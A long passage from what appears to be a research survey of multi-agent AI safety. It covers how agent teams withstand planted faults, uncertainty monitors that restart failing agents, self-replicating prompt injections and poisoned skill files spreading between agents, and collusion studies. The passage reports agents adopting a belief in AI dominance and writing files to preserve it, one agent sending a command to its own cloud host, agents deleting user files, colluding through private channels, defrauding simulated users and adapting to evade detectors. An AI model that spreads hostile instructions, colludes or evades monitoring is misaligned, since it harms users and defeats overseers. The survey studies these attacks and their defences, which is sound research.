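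| Fault | MetaGPT's robustness score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated, looping or misdirected messages | Over 93% | Not tested elsewhere |
| Wrong values or format in a tool call | Over 90% | CAMEL was lower |
| Important information removed | Over 90% | CAMEL: about 67% |
| Plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | Table-Critic: over 89% |
| False facts in an agent's output | 23–45% | CAMEL gained little from the stronger model |
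| Conflicting roles in one prompt | 24–32% | CAMEL: 61–70%; Table-Critic: 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague request | At most 14% | Table-Critic: 17–41% |
| Order to trust another agent blindly | 0% | CAMEL: 0%; Table-Critic: 6% or 71% |

MetaGPT's code filters out duplicate messages before any agent reads them, and a badly formatted tool call produces an error that the agent can respond to. Missing information is often still in MetaGPT's shared message pool, where a later agent can look it up. CAMEL has no such pool, and its scores are the hardest to interpret because it solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks without any fault, and a second run without faults would probably have solved a somewhat different set.

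The low scores for vague requests are weak evidence about how well the agents work together. In one example, "Sort by revenue descending" becomes "Organize the data appropriately". The agents cannot recover the original request by checking with each other, so the only good response is to ask the user, and some of the systems gave agents no way to do that.

Jia and colleagues say that designs with repeated checking neutralised over 40% of the faults that broke linear workflows. This figure appears to rest on the 45-point gap between Table-Critic and MetaGPT on impossible plans. But Table-Critic was answering questions about tables while MetaGPT was writing programs, so the difference in tasks could explain part of the gap. Testing MetaGPT with and without a judge on the same problems would be a fairer comparison.

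GPT-5, the stronger model, withstood some faults better than DeepSeek-V3 and others worse. With false facts planted in its messages, MetaGPT kept 45% of its successes on GPT-5 and 23% on DeepSeek-V3, probably because GPT-5 was better at comparing what it received with the original task. The result reversed when the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally and then planted errors in that agent's reasoning. The robustness score was 6% with GPT-5, which obeyed the instruction, and 71% with DeepSeek-V3, which often ignored it and checked the reasoning anyway.

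The experiment shows that a badly written role prompt can do more damage when the model follows instructions closely. Huang, Zhou and colleagues found something similar with older models. Rewriting an agent's role prompt to make the agent faulty lowered performance by 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and 18.2% with GPT-4o, apparently because GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to make subtle mistakes. Corrupting messages directly, which doesn't depend on how well the faulty agent follows instructions, did about equal damage with both models. These results don't show that weaker models make safer reviewers, because a judge that ignores a harmful instruction by accident may ignore a useful one too.

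### How an error gets past review

A reviewer is less likely to catch an error that looks like normal work. In the AutoGen experiments, 20.7% of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When a message arrived readable but missing part of its content, the figure was 76.2%. In one run, a verifier accepted evidence that lacked three required fields. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete. The 76.2% therefore includes some correct answers with poor support as well as wrong answers.

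Obvious errors are easier for the group to handle than subtle ones, and sometimes they help. Huang, Zhou and colleagues found that broken syntax did less damage than code that looked right but did the wrong thing. In three systems, performance improved when the researchers raised the share of corrupted lines in a message from 40% to 60%, because the other agents noticed the problem and asked for a correction. In one CAMEL run, the user agent complained about a planted bug, and the assistant fixed both that bug and an older one that nobody had mentioned.

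Agents can also accept a problem as settled because an earlier agent said so. In another programming task, the agents noticed a faulty line when it had no comment beside it. When the researchers added a comment saying the bug had been fixed, the agents did not fix it. This happened in all six systems. A real programmer agent could easily leave such a comment after a failed repair, and the reviewer would then read it along with the code.

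To limit the damage from a faulty agent, Huang, Zhou and colleagues told every agent in its role prompt to question what it receives, and added an inspector agent that checked and corrected all messages. On Self-collaboration, a linear system that writes code, a faulty role prompt had cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Together, the two additions raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. These are GPT-3.5 results on short programming problems, where a capable reader can often find the mistake in the code itself.

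If the evidence itself is wrong or missing, a reviewer needs to get it again from an unaffected source. Zhou and colleagues combined checks on the evidence with a way to fetch it again. This rescued all 18 sequential runs in which only the first delivery was corrupt, but none when the same fault also affected the replacement.

Agreement between agents can hide an error in another way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared five ways of organizing agents on 100 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Every agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same tools. In one structure, three agents made separate forecasts and the system averaged them. In another, the agents revised their forecasts until they were within 0.05 of each other.

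Suppose two agents put the chance of an event at 0.7 and the third, with good reason, puts it at 0.2. Their average is 0.53, but if the third agent gives in, the group's consensus is 0.7. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the event doesn't happen, the average scores 0.28 and the consensus 0.49. If it does happen, the consensus scores better, at 0.09 against 0.22. Giving up a minority view therefore does the most harm when the majority is wrong.

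To separate different kinds of error, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov split the average Brier score into three parts:

$$B = \text{UNC} + \text{REL} - \text{RES}$$

UNC is the uncertainty in the questions themselves. REL measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happen, and RES measures how well the forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The researchers predicted that forced consensus would lower RES because every agent would move towards one prominent early estimate. They also expected a pipeline of research, analysis and forecasting to depend heavily on its first stage, since later stages would build on a wrong starting point without checking it.

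Three of their five predictions held. Forced consensus differed most clearly from the other structures, but no difference between any two structures remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers estimated that detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 350 questions per structure, and they had 100. Other evidence supports the idea that agreement suppresses correct minorities. The researchers cite work by Wynn and colleagues that documented it in debates, and it fits the mathematics run described earlier, in which a solver gave up the correct answer.

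*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) instead proposes weighting each agent's messages by a measure of its confidence. This could protect a well-informed minority, but it would also give a confidently wrong agent more influence.

### Stopping an agent before it does damage

Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tried to detect a failing agent during the run. They call an agent "rogue" if it causes the group to fail, usually through confusion rather than malice. Their main test is a detective game. In one version, the first agent has a description of the culprit, the second has descriptions of all ten suspects, and they have to exchange information. A wrong accusation ends the game.

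The monitor looks at how sure the model is when it names a suspect. One of its measures is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to option $i$. If it gives one suspect 97% and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the entropy is about 0.2, compared with 2.3 when all ten are equally likely. A small classifier, trained on earlier games, combines such measures with the turn number to estimate the chance of success. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system restarts the game.

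With one restart allowed, success in this version rose by 6.1% for GPT-4o, 10.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and 10.3% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Allowing a second restart raised the average gain from 9.0% to 11.8%. In a version where all agents had the same abilities, the gains from one restart were between 4.1% and 7.0%, and a second restart added nothing. The researchers also tried the monitor on a fishing simulation in which agents share a limited stock. Because the agents can't put fish back, the system could only rerun their latest discussion. The gain reached 20%, but the test had only 20 games.

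Barbi and colleagues had to train a separate monitor for each environment and type of agent, and each monitor needed examples of success. Two of the weaker models almost never succeeded in the fishing simulation, so the researchers could not train a monitor for them. Restarting also gets much harder when an agent has already sent an email or changed a database.

The monitor's reliance on uncertainty is a more basic limitation. It suits an agent that is about to guess, but an agent that has read a false claim or is following a corrupted role prompt may be quite certain of its next step, and the monitor would then be unlikely to intervene.

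## Instructions that spread from agent to agent

Most of the experiments described so far made one agent faulty and did not change the other agents' instructions. A hostile instruction can do more damage, because an agent that obeys it may also pass it to another agent, making that agent faulty too.

How far the damage spreads depends on the type of attack. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. If a user jailbreaks the programmer in the tic-tac-toe pair, the programmer might write malware, but the reviewer still follows its own instructions. A prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. If the programmer opens a file containing such text and copies it into a message to the reviewer, the reviewer may obey it too. But the text includes no instruction to pass it on, so the spread probably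 ends there. A self-replicating prompt is an injection that also instructs agents to send it to others. A reviewer that obeyed it would include it in its next message, and so would any agent that obeyed that message.

### How fast an infection can grow

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, ran the largest simulations of this kind, with up to a million agents that could process images and text. Most of the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model. Each agent had a role description, a record of its last few chats and an album of recent images. In every round, the simulation randomly split the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them up. The questioner chose an image from its album, wrote a question about it and sent both to the answerer. The answerer replied and stored the image in its own album.

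The researchers then gave one agent a specially altered image. Agents tended to choose it from their albums, and it made them produce a harmful sentence. Answerers stored every image they received, so the image spread without any agent having to be persuaded.

The speed of the spread follows from a short calculation. Let $c$ be the share of agents that carry the image, $\beta$ the chance that a carrying questioner infects a clean answerer, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. In a random pair, the questioner carries the image and the answerer does not with probability $c(1-c)$. With $N$ agents there are $N/2$ pairs, so a round produces about $\frac{N}{2}\beta c(1-c)$ new carriers. Dividing by $N$ and subtracting the recoveries gives the change in the share:

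$$\Delta c \approx \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

The 2 is there because an agent can infect others only as a questioner, which is its role half the time. At the start $c$ is tiny and $1-c$ is almost 1, so the number of carriers multiplies by about $1 + \beta/2 - \gamma$ each round. It grows only if $\beta > 2\gamma$. Growth stops when new infections and recoveries balance, at

$$c^* = 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}$$

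Gu and colleagues derive the same threshold and plateau but also allow for carriers that show no symptoms. If a carrier produces harmful output with probability $\alpha$ in a given round, the visibly infected share is only $\alpha c$.

In an invented case where $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the number of carriers at first grows by a factor of 1.3 per round, and the infection levels off at 75% of the population. According to the equation, an infection that starts with one carrier reaches half of that plateau in about 25 rounds among a thousand agents and about 51 among a million. The time grows with the logarithm of the population. An attacker who corrupted one agent per round would need 375 rounds to reach the same share of a thousand agents and 375,000 rounds for a million.

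The equation describes averages, so it is unreliable when there is only one carrier, because that carrier may lose the image before infecting anyone. If recovery is as random as the equation assumes, the infection in the invented case dies out by chance about one time in six.

The simulations matched the theory fairly well. With 256 agents and the simpler of two chat styles, 90% of the agents were producing the harmful text by round 16. The equation predicts round 17 if every exposure infects an agent and no agent recovers. When the attacker instead jailbroke one new agent per round, only an eighth of the agents were affected after 32 rounds.

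In the million-agent experiment, the researchers planted the image in 1,024 agents to save computing, although an illustration at the front of the paper describes a single infected agent. Near-total infection took 27 to 31 rounds. By the same equation, starting from one agent would have taken about 17 rounds longer. This hardly changes the conclusion, since the delay is small for a population of that size.

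Agents with less memory recover sooner, because new images push old ones out of a small album faster. In one setting, 88% of agents produced the harmful text at round 16 when albums held six images, compared with 54% when they held two. In some failed attacks, the image kept spreading while fewer and fewer of its carriers produced the harmful text. Someone who watched only for harmful output would have underestimated how many agents carried the image.

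### When an instruction has to copy itself

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied text that the agents themselves had to pass on, whereas in Agent Smith the memory system did the copying. They used GPT models in two simple arrangements. In one, an agent read outside material and passed its work down a chain of agents. In the other, a small society of agents talked to each other and kept memories of what they had heard.

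Lee and Tiwari also varied how much of the conversation each agent could see. With global messaging, every agent sees the full history, including any hostile instruction that enters at the start, even if no agent repeats it. With local messaging, an agent sees only what its neighbour sends. A self-replicating instruction can still spread this way, but others usually disappear at the first handoff. The self-replicating version generally did better, and groups were highly susceptible even when agents did not share all their messages. Hiding messages from most of the group is therefore not a sufficient defence, at least for the GPT models of 2024.

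In a chain, one failed handoff also ends the spread, whereas a carrier in a randomly mixing crowd that fails to infect one partner gets another chance in a later round. If each agent in a chain of five passes the instruction on with probability 0.8, the instruction survives all four handoffs with probability $0.8^4$, or about 41%.

The results of both studies depend on assumptions about how agents meet, which models they run on, whether they trust what they receive, and how long they remember it. The table compares these assumptions with the 2023 designs of the four libraries.

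| Assumption | CAMEL | ChatDev | MetaGPT | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents meet at random | No, one fixed pair | No, pairs in a fixed order | No, subscriptions decide | No; a group chat can pick speakers at random, but everyone hears them |
| All agents run on the same model | Usually | Usually | Usually | Developer's choice |
| Agents trust each other's messages | Mostly, though the assistant may decline harmful requests | Mostly | Mostly, since each role builds on earlier documents | Depends on the prompts |
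| Memory carries messages onward | Both agents keep the whole conversation | Full dialogue within a phase, only solutions between phases | A shared message pool | A shared conversation in group chats |

None of the four meets the random-mixing assumption, so the spread equation does not describe them. A software team of five agents is also too small for exponential growth. The other assumptions mostly hold, and they are enough for a hostile instruction to reach the whole team. In an AutoGen group chat, this can happen in one step because the manager broadcasts every reply. In MetaGPT, an instruction that gets into the requirements document reaches every role that subscribes to it. ChatDev discards the discussion at the end of each phase, which may remove an instruction hidden in the dialogue, but it passes the code on intact.

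The attack in Agent Smith did not always require identical models. Gu and colleagues also ran a population that was half LLaVA-1.5 and half InstructBLIP, another open model, using an image designed to work on both, and nearly all agents of both kinds became infected. This shows that an attacker who knows which models are in use can infect a mixed population, but not what happens when the attacker has prepared for only one of the models.

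### Tests on the models of 2026

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models and gave the agents real tools. They use "mind virus" to mean an idea or goal that makes agents who adopt it pass it on through ordinary messages. They used an automated search to find versions that spread well, so their results show what a determined attacker might achieve but don't measure how often such ideas arise by themselves.

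In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One started out infected with an idea and could only send messages to the others. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its final memory notes clearly advocated the idea. The belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash. It did not spread among agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

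Harmless ideas spread more widely than harmful ones. After an enthusiasm for whales spread through a group of Haiku 4.5 agents, they began writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers. This is still a concern, because the agents had stopped doing the work they were given.

Gemini 3 Flash agents that adopted the idea of AI dominance often wrote files meant to preserve it. More serious steps were rare, though in one of 20 trials an agent sent a command to the cloud service on which it appeared to be running. Adoption was much lower when the infected agent could reach only one teammate, because the idea often failed to spread from that teammate to the next. But these versions of the idea had been optimised for a fully connected team, so a search aimed at the harder layout might have found more effective ones.

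The second setting was closer to a large, loose network. Two agents met, exchanged messages for up to ten turns each, and then forgot the conversation except for what they had written to files. An infected agent next met a new partner, and so on for up to ten meetings. The files were modeled on those of OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal agents. One file holds the agent's personality and goals. The program inserts it into the agent's prompt at the start of every session, and the agent can edit it.

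Agents that had written the instruction into that file infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. Agents that had stored it in some other file did so in only 17%, mostly because they never tried to pass it on. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, if each meeting in this setting transmits the instruction with probability $p$, the infection tends to grow when a carrier meets more than $1/p$ others. The threshold is about two agents at 55% and about six at 17%.

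The content of a message often changed as it spread. In one chain, a message about the superiority of American technology turned into a remark about the kind of processor and operating system the agents were using. Such a message could keep spreading at the same rate after losing its original point. The infection rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the infected agents will do.

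Newer or more capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.4 resisted the idea of AI dominance, but it was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5 to instructions to carry out specific actions. These ranged from creating a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. In the same tests, Sonnet 4.6 refused completely, removed the instruction from its own file and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when it had no defined personality. Whether a model treats self-replication as suspicious seems to matter more than its general ability.

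Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but currently limited. They point out that in a team sharing one machine, an attacker who controls a single agent may already have all the access they need, so they would gain little by infecting the rest. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect spread to become more useful to attackers when companies give sensitive permissions to agents that outsiders can reach only through several other agents.

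Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, takes the result to mean that the risk is easy to mitigate at present, but adds that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread. That worry seems fair, because the messages being searched for were full of strange talk about resonance, protocols and consciousness, and an idea that spread because it helped agents finish a task might look much more ordinary. In the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for instance, an agent cited what its peers were doing as a reason to continue.

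### Files that many agents load

A skill file contains instructions for an agent on how to do a particular job. People publish and download these files much as they do ordinary software, and an agent may give them the same authority as its standing instructions.

In *Poisoned Skills*, Manjusha and Emani (2026) measured how a corrupted skill file affects one agent. They asked seven open models 270 forbidden questions. With a harmless file, the models gave a forbidden answer 0.5% of the time on average. With the corrupted file, the average was 45%, ranging from 14% for the most resistant model to 69% for the least. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers had not yet checked their automatic judge against human labels, but the increase is large enough to leave little doubt about the effect.

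No agent in that experiment passed anything to another. The attack is a jailbreak that happens again each time someone installs the file, so the number of affected agents depends on downloads, not on how many agents are already infected. It becomes self-replicating only if an infected agent recommends the file to others.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility on unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded. Attacks that used shared skills succeeded 82% of the time and worked on every model. The infection could spread for up to five hops without further help from the attacker. It weakened mainly when agents had to rewrite the message, because each rewrite could lose part of it. A shared file avoids this problem because every agent gets the same copy. An adapted version of the attack succeeded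 at similar rates on Hermes Agent, which was developed independently.

These rates are not directly comparable with those in *Mind Viruses*, because the models and messages differed. But both studies found the same weakness, a file that an agent can change and then obeys in every later session. The 2023 designs of the four libraries do not depend on such a file. A developer who adds long-term memory or downloadable skills to one of them would create much the same weakness.

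### Bias without a visible instruction

A filter can detect suspicious instructions only if the messages show some sign of them. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bias can spread through messages that never mention it. Getting a language model to favour a certain number can, oddly, also make it more likely to name, say, the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers told the first of six agents to favour such a number and to share that preference. Each agent then wrote to the next, and the researchers discarded the few conversations in which an agent mentioned the animal.

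Averaged over ten such numbers, the last agent named the lion 3.1 times as often as a model that had taken part in no conversation. Part of that increase came from talking about any numbers at all. Compared with conversations about randomly chosen numbers, the increase was 2.1-fold for the last agent and about 20-fold for the first. At the end of the chain, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

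The evidence for harm is weaker. The researchers also chose numbers that made a model more or less accurate on questions about common misconceptions, and tested them in a chain of three agents. A model with a neutral prompt answered 78.7% correctly. After the conversation, the third agent scored 73.8% with the numbers meant to lower accuracy and 74.2% with the numbers meant to raise it. Almost all of the 4.9-point drop came from having a strange conversation first, and only 0.4 points came from the hidden bias.

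Weckbecker and colleagues used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The link between a number and an animal differs from model to model, so this attack depends more on identical models than any other described here. Anderson rightly notes that hidden associations would be much harder to filter than explicit messages, but so far their effect on behaviour that matters is very small.

Agents may also influence each other simply by how they act. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that ordinary agents became more antisocial after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents.

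### What stops the spread

In the spread equation, a defence works if it makes $\beta$ no greater than $2\gamma$. In the invented case, where $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, it would have to cut the chance of infection to 0.2 or raise the chance of recovery to 0.4. Weaker measures still help, and raising the chance of recovery to 0.3 would lower the plateau from 75% to 25%.

It is also enough to protect part of the population. If a share $v$ of the agents is immune, a carrier wastes that share of its meetings, and the infection dies out when

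$$v \geq 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}$$

This is the same expression as the one for the plateau, so in the invented case 75% of the agents would need protection. The calculation assumes that immune agents mix with everyone else, so it is less reassuring for a company whose only agents with sensitive permissions all run on the same susceptible model.

Gu and colleagues left open how to design a practical defence. Flipping, resizing or compressing images slowed but did not stop their attack, which used an image prepared to withstand those changes. Lee and Tiwari proposed labelling every message that comes from an agent, so that the receiving model does not mistake it for a request from the user. A label identifies the source of a message but does not determine how the model responds to it. Lee and Tiwari recommended combining the labels with existing safeguards, and found that the combination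 significantly reduced the spread.

The simplest defence, a paragraph in an agent's personality file warning about ideas that promote their own spread, had the strongest effect. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added it, infection almost disappeared, and it stayed that low when they ran their automated search against the warned agents. In many cases the warned agent persuaded its infected partner to remove the instruction, so the warning raised $\gamma$ in the equation as well as lowering $\beta$.

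There are reasons not to rely on the warning alone. It described exactly what the agents were about to encounter, and the researchers call for testing it with more thorough attacks. A warning might also make agents ignore legitimate requests from their colleagues, an effect that an infection rate does not measure. And it offers no obvious protection against a bias that contains no instruction.

Agents with no task and no defined personality were the most susceptible. Having a task made agents less likely to spread the instruction, but mainly because infected agents got distracted by their work and forgot to pass it on, which is not a reliable defence. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them more suspicious of messages. In a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the search produced no message that spread successfully through posts alone. A version that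 also used conventional malicious software had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts but no evidence that any had been very successful.

Restrictions enforced outside the model do not depend on its judgement. For example, an agent that cannot edit its own standing instructions cannot add a hostile one, however persuasive the message it receives. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's existing sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the machine, stopped their attack completely. However, none of the public configurations they examined had the necessary controls switched on.

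## Collusion between agents

A sandbox can keep a hostile instruction away from an agent, but agents can also do harm by cooperating with each other, even when the system contains no hostile text. Agents collude when some of them coordinate towards an end that harms the joint task or a third party. Researchers can easily mistake other behaviour for collusion.

### What counts as collusion

If the tic-tac-toe programmer and reviewer agree that one will write the rules and the other the graphics, their coordination is ordinary teamwork because it harms nobody. If both forget about draws because they run on the same model, the user is harmed, but this is a shared error because neither agent's mistake depends on the other's.

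Similar behaviour without communication is harder to classify. Suppose two shops use agents to set prices, and both agents raise them in the same week. If wholesale costs have gone up, each agent would have raised its price whatever the other did, so this is not collusion. But each agent might instead keep its price high only because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut. The agents then coordinate through prices alone, which economists call tacit collusion. To test for this, a researcher can hold costs fixed, lower one shop's price and see how the other responds. An honest competitor would also cut its price, so the researcher must also check whether prices are normally above the competitive level.

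Two agents that approve each other's bad work are colluding if one approval depends on the other. They may instead be careless, or lenient with everyone. To distinguish these cases, a researcher could tell the first agent that the second has just rejected its work. If the first then becomes strict with the second but stays lenient with other agents, the two were probably trading favours, even if no message mentions a deal.

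*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) defines collusion by its results alone. It uses a definition from Foxabbott and colleagues under which at least two colluders each do better than in normal play and their victims do worse. This avoids guessing at intentions, but two sellers who independently got better at their jobs would also meet the definition. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) requires secret coordination against the intended rules, whether tacit or through direct messages.

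Explaining when collusion happens takes experiments as well as a definition. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) points out that a list of group risks doesn't identify the rules, information or mix of agents that produce them. Researchers' experiments differ in how much of the collusion they set up. If researchers tell agents to collude, they can measure how much damage the agents are able to do. If they offer a secret advantage that the agents may decline, they can measure how willing the agents are to collude. Only experiments that give agents an ordinary goal, such as profit, can test whether collusion arises without anyone requesting it or providing the means.

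### Agents told to collude

Two studies from 2025 used OASIS, the social simulator from CAMEL's developers. OASIS did not support organised groups, so the researchers added private communication and shared memory.

Ren, Xie and colleagues simulated 900 ordinary users and 100 malicious ones, mainly using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. They told each malicious agent in its prompt that it belonged to a group trying to spread misinformation. In a second setting, the group promoted fraudulent sellers in an online shop. Some groups had a leader that assigned tasks, while in the others each agent could see which posts came from its accomplices and decided for itself what to do. The leaderless groups got more likes and reposts for false posts and made more money in the shop, apparently because their members tried a wider range of tactics.

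The agents also adapted to countermeasures. When the platform put warning labels on their posts, they wrote new, more careful ones. When it banned some of them, the rest began to write more like ordinary users, and the GPT-4 detector's accuracy fell from about 95% to 91% over ten rounds of checks.

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied financial fraud by ten fraudsters among 100 ordinary users. To isolate the effect of coordination, they gave every fraudster the same goal and changed only whether the fraudsters could talk privately. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 17% of users without the private channel and 41% with it. Ordinary variation probably doesn't explain this 24-point gap, since results for DeepSeek-V3 in what appears to be the same basic set-up range only from 11% to 18% across the paper.

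The study also used MAST to examine how the fraudulent agents failed. Most models tended to repeat steps, miss stopping points and drift off the task, which also hold back honest groups. DeepSeek-R1 had fewer of these problems. Agents that get better at legitimate teamwork may therefore also get better at fraud.

The 41% comes from simulated victims running on Qwen2.5-32B, so it does not estimate how many people such a group could cheat. Success also depended heavily on the victims' model. DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters deceived 11% of the Qwen victims but only 1% of victims running on DeepSeek-V3. A monitor that read public posts and removed suspicious accounts cut the same fraudsters' success from 15% to 3%.

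### A private channel in a cooperative team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), released in February and since revised, studies collusion inside a team that is supposed to share one goal, unlike malicious accounts on a social network, which are outsiders from the start. In one task, agents acting for software engineers divide up tickets, the small jobs on a project's to-do list. Each agent knows its own skills and free hours. The agents discuss the options for several rounds, then each claims one ticket or none. The team gains points for completed and urgent tickets, and loses points for poor matches and when two agents claim the same ticket. Other tasks involve scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies between hospitals.

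Because the joint score is explicit, the researchers can measure how far a coalition pulls the team away from it. Let $F(x)$ be the team's score when $x$ lists everyone's choices, and let $x^*$ be the best joint outcome. For larger problems, where nobody can compute the best outcome, the result of a normal run takes its place. A coalition $S$ makes choices $x_S$ while the others make choices $x_{-S}$, and the coalition is collusive by at least $\Delta$ if

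$$F(x^*) - F(x_S, x_{-S}) \geq \Delta$$

If the team could score 100 but scores only 85 with the coalition's choices, the loss is 15. Two agents could cause the same loss by mistake, so Nakamura and colleagues also look at which agents bear it. Let $\delta_i$ be the number of points agent $i$ could have gained by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the average $\delta$ of the outsiders minus the average $\delta$ of the members. If each outsider could have gained 4 points and each member 1, the advantage is 3.

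The hospital task shows why both measures are needed. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies could benefit themselves while the overall loss stayed at its normal level. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer ways to benefit themselves and often failed to do so. An auditor who checked only the team's score would have missed the successful coalitions.

The best-known result concerns what the team calls "unprompted collusion". For each of 19 models, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with runs that had only the public channel. A judge model, GPT-5.4, also rated the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

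| Change from runs without a private channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the judge's score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The abstract describes this as a propensity to collude in most models, but 11 out of 19 is weak support for that, since 19 coin tosses produce at least 11 heads about a third of the time. The paper's statistical appendix is more cautious. The private channel changed what agents said, raising the judge's score by an average of 0.51, which is clearly more than chance. Its average effect on what they did, measured by the pair's advantage, was not distinguishable from zero.

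Even the change in messages may be fairly innocent. In one unprompted example, an agent tells its partner which job it will take, gives its skills as the reason, and suggests that they avoid duplicates. On one of the judge's scales, a score of 2 means coordination that could be normal cooperation. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk. The best evidence for unprompted collusion in actions comes from GPT-4.1-mini, whose pairs gained a significant advantage across 50 repetitions. The researchers had picked that model for the larger test because it already looked suspicious, and they treat the result as exploratory.

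In "collusion on paper", agents plan in their messages to favour each other but often don't carry out the plan. Pairs running on Kimi-K2 gained little even when the researchers told them to collude and let them choose first, although better options were available. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to poor coordination. If they are right, a better model might carry out the same plan, so an incriminating message is a useful warning even when no harm has followed.

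#### Persuasion and network shape

In further tests, the researchers told coalitions to influence their colleagues in one of three ways: presenting a bad choice as helpful (misdirection), claiming authority, or offering a favour in return. They tested each tactic with three models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Kimi-K2) on three network shapes. Misdirection and claims of authority each improved the coalition's average result in five of the nine combinations, and trading favours did so in three. When misdirection backfired, it increased the coalition's regret by at most 40%, whereas claiming authority could more than double it because the colluders acted more boldly and claimed the same ticket. Each average covers only five random seeds, so the ranking of the tactics could easily change.

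Network shape had a clearer effect on lies. In the meeting task, which used GPT-4.1-mini, several agents repeated the same false claim that a colleague was away all week. On most networks, belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of liars, though the final schedules suffered less. When each liar told a different story, few agents believed the lies on networks where everyone was at most two steps apart, because the agents could check with each other. But the schedules got worse. Counting false beliefs would therefore have given the wrong idea of which attack did more damage.

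Two defences worked well in small tests. A monitor that read the private channel and reported deals on the public one cut the advantage of GPT-5.4-mini pairs from 3.8 to 0.4. In the meeting task, giving agents a reliable record of the absent colleague's availability reduced the cases in which they accepted the lie from 8 in 40 to none. But agents may be able to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which would make monitoring much harder.

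ChatDev's agents talk privately in pairs, which creates a similar weakness, although none of these experiments used ChatDev. An AutoGen group chat has no private channel unless the developer adds one.

### Agents offered an unfair advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz, whose study first appeared in May 2026, asked agents whether they wanted a private channel, rather than simply switching it on as Nakamura and colleagues did. Their agents played two competitive four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put down cards and may lie about them. They risk elimination if they are caught lying or if they challenge an honest play. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans a polluted river, and players can briefly freeze each other.

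One player was offered a secret tool, either a private channel or private strategic hints. It could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, who also had to agree. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. Ten of the twelve models in the main test accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused.

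The researchers then described the same tools neutrally, calling them private and exclusive but not unfair, and without mentioning fighting the other players. The table gives acceptance rates for the two models that refused, one that accepted, and four newer models tested later.

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
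| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The newer models refused the openly unfair offers more often than most of the older ones, but the neutral wording undid nearly all of that. This is a serious weakness, because someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to call the tool unfair. This result is weaker evidence that the models are willing to cheat, because people use private channels for many honest purposes, and a model that accepts one without a warning may not have considered the effect on the other players.

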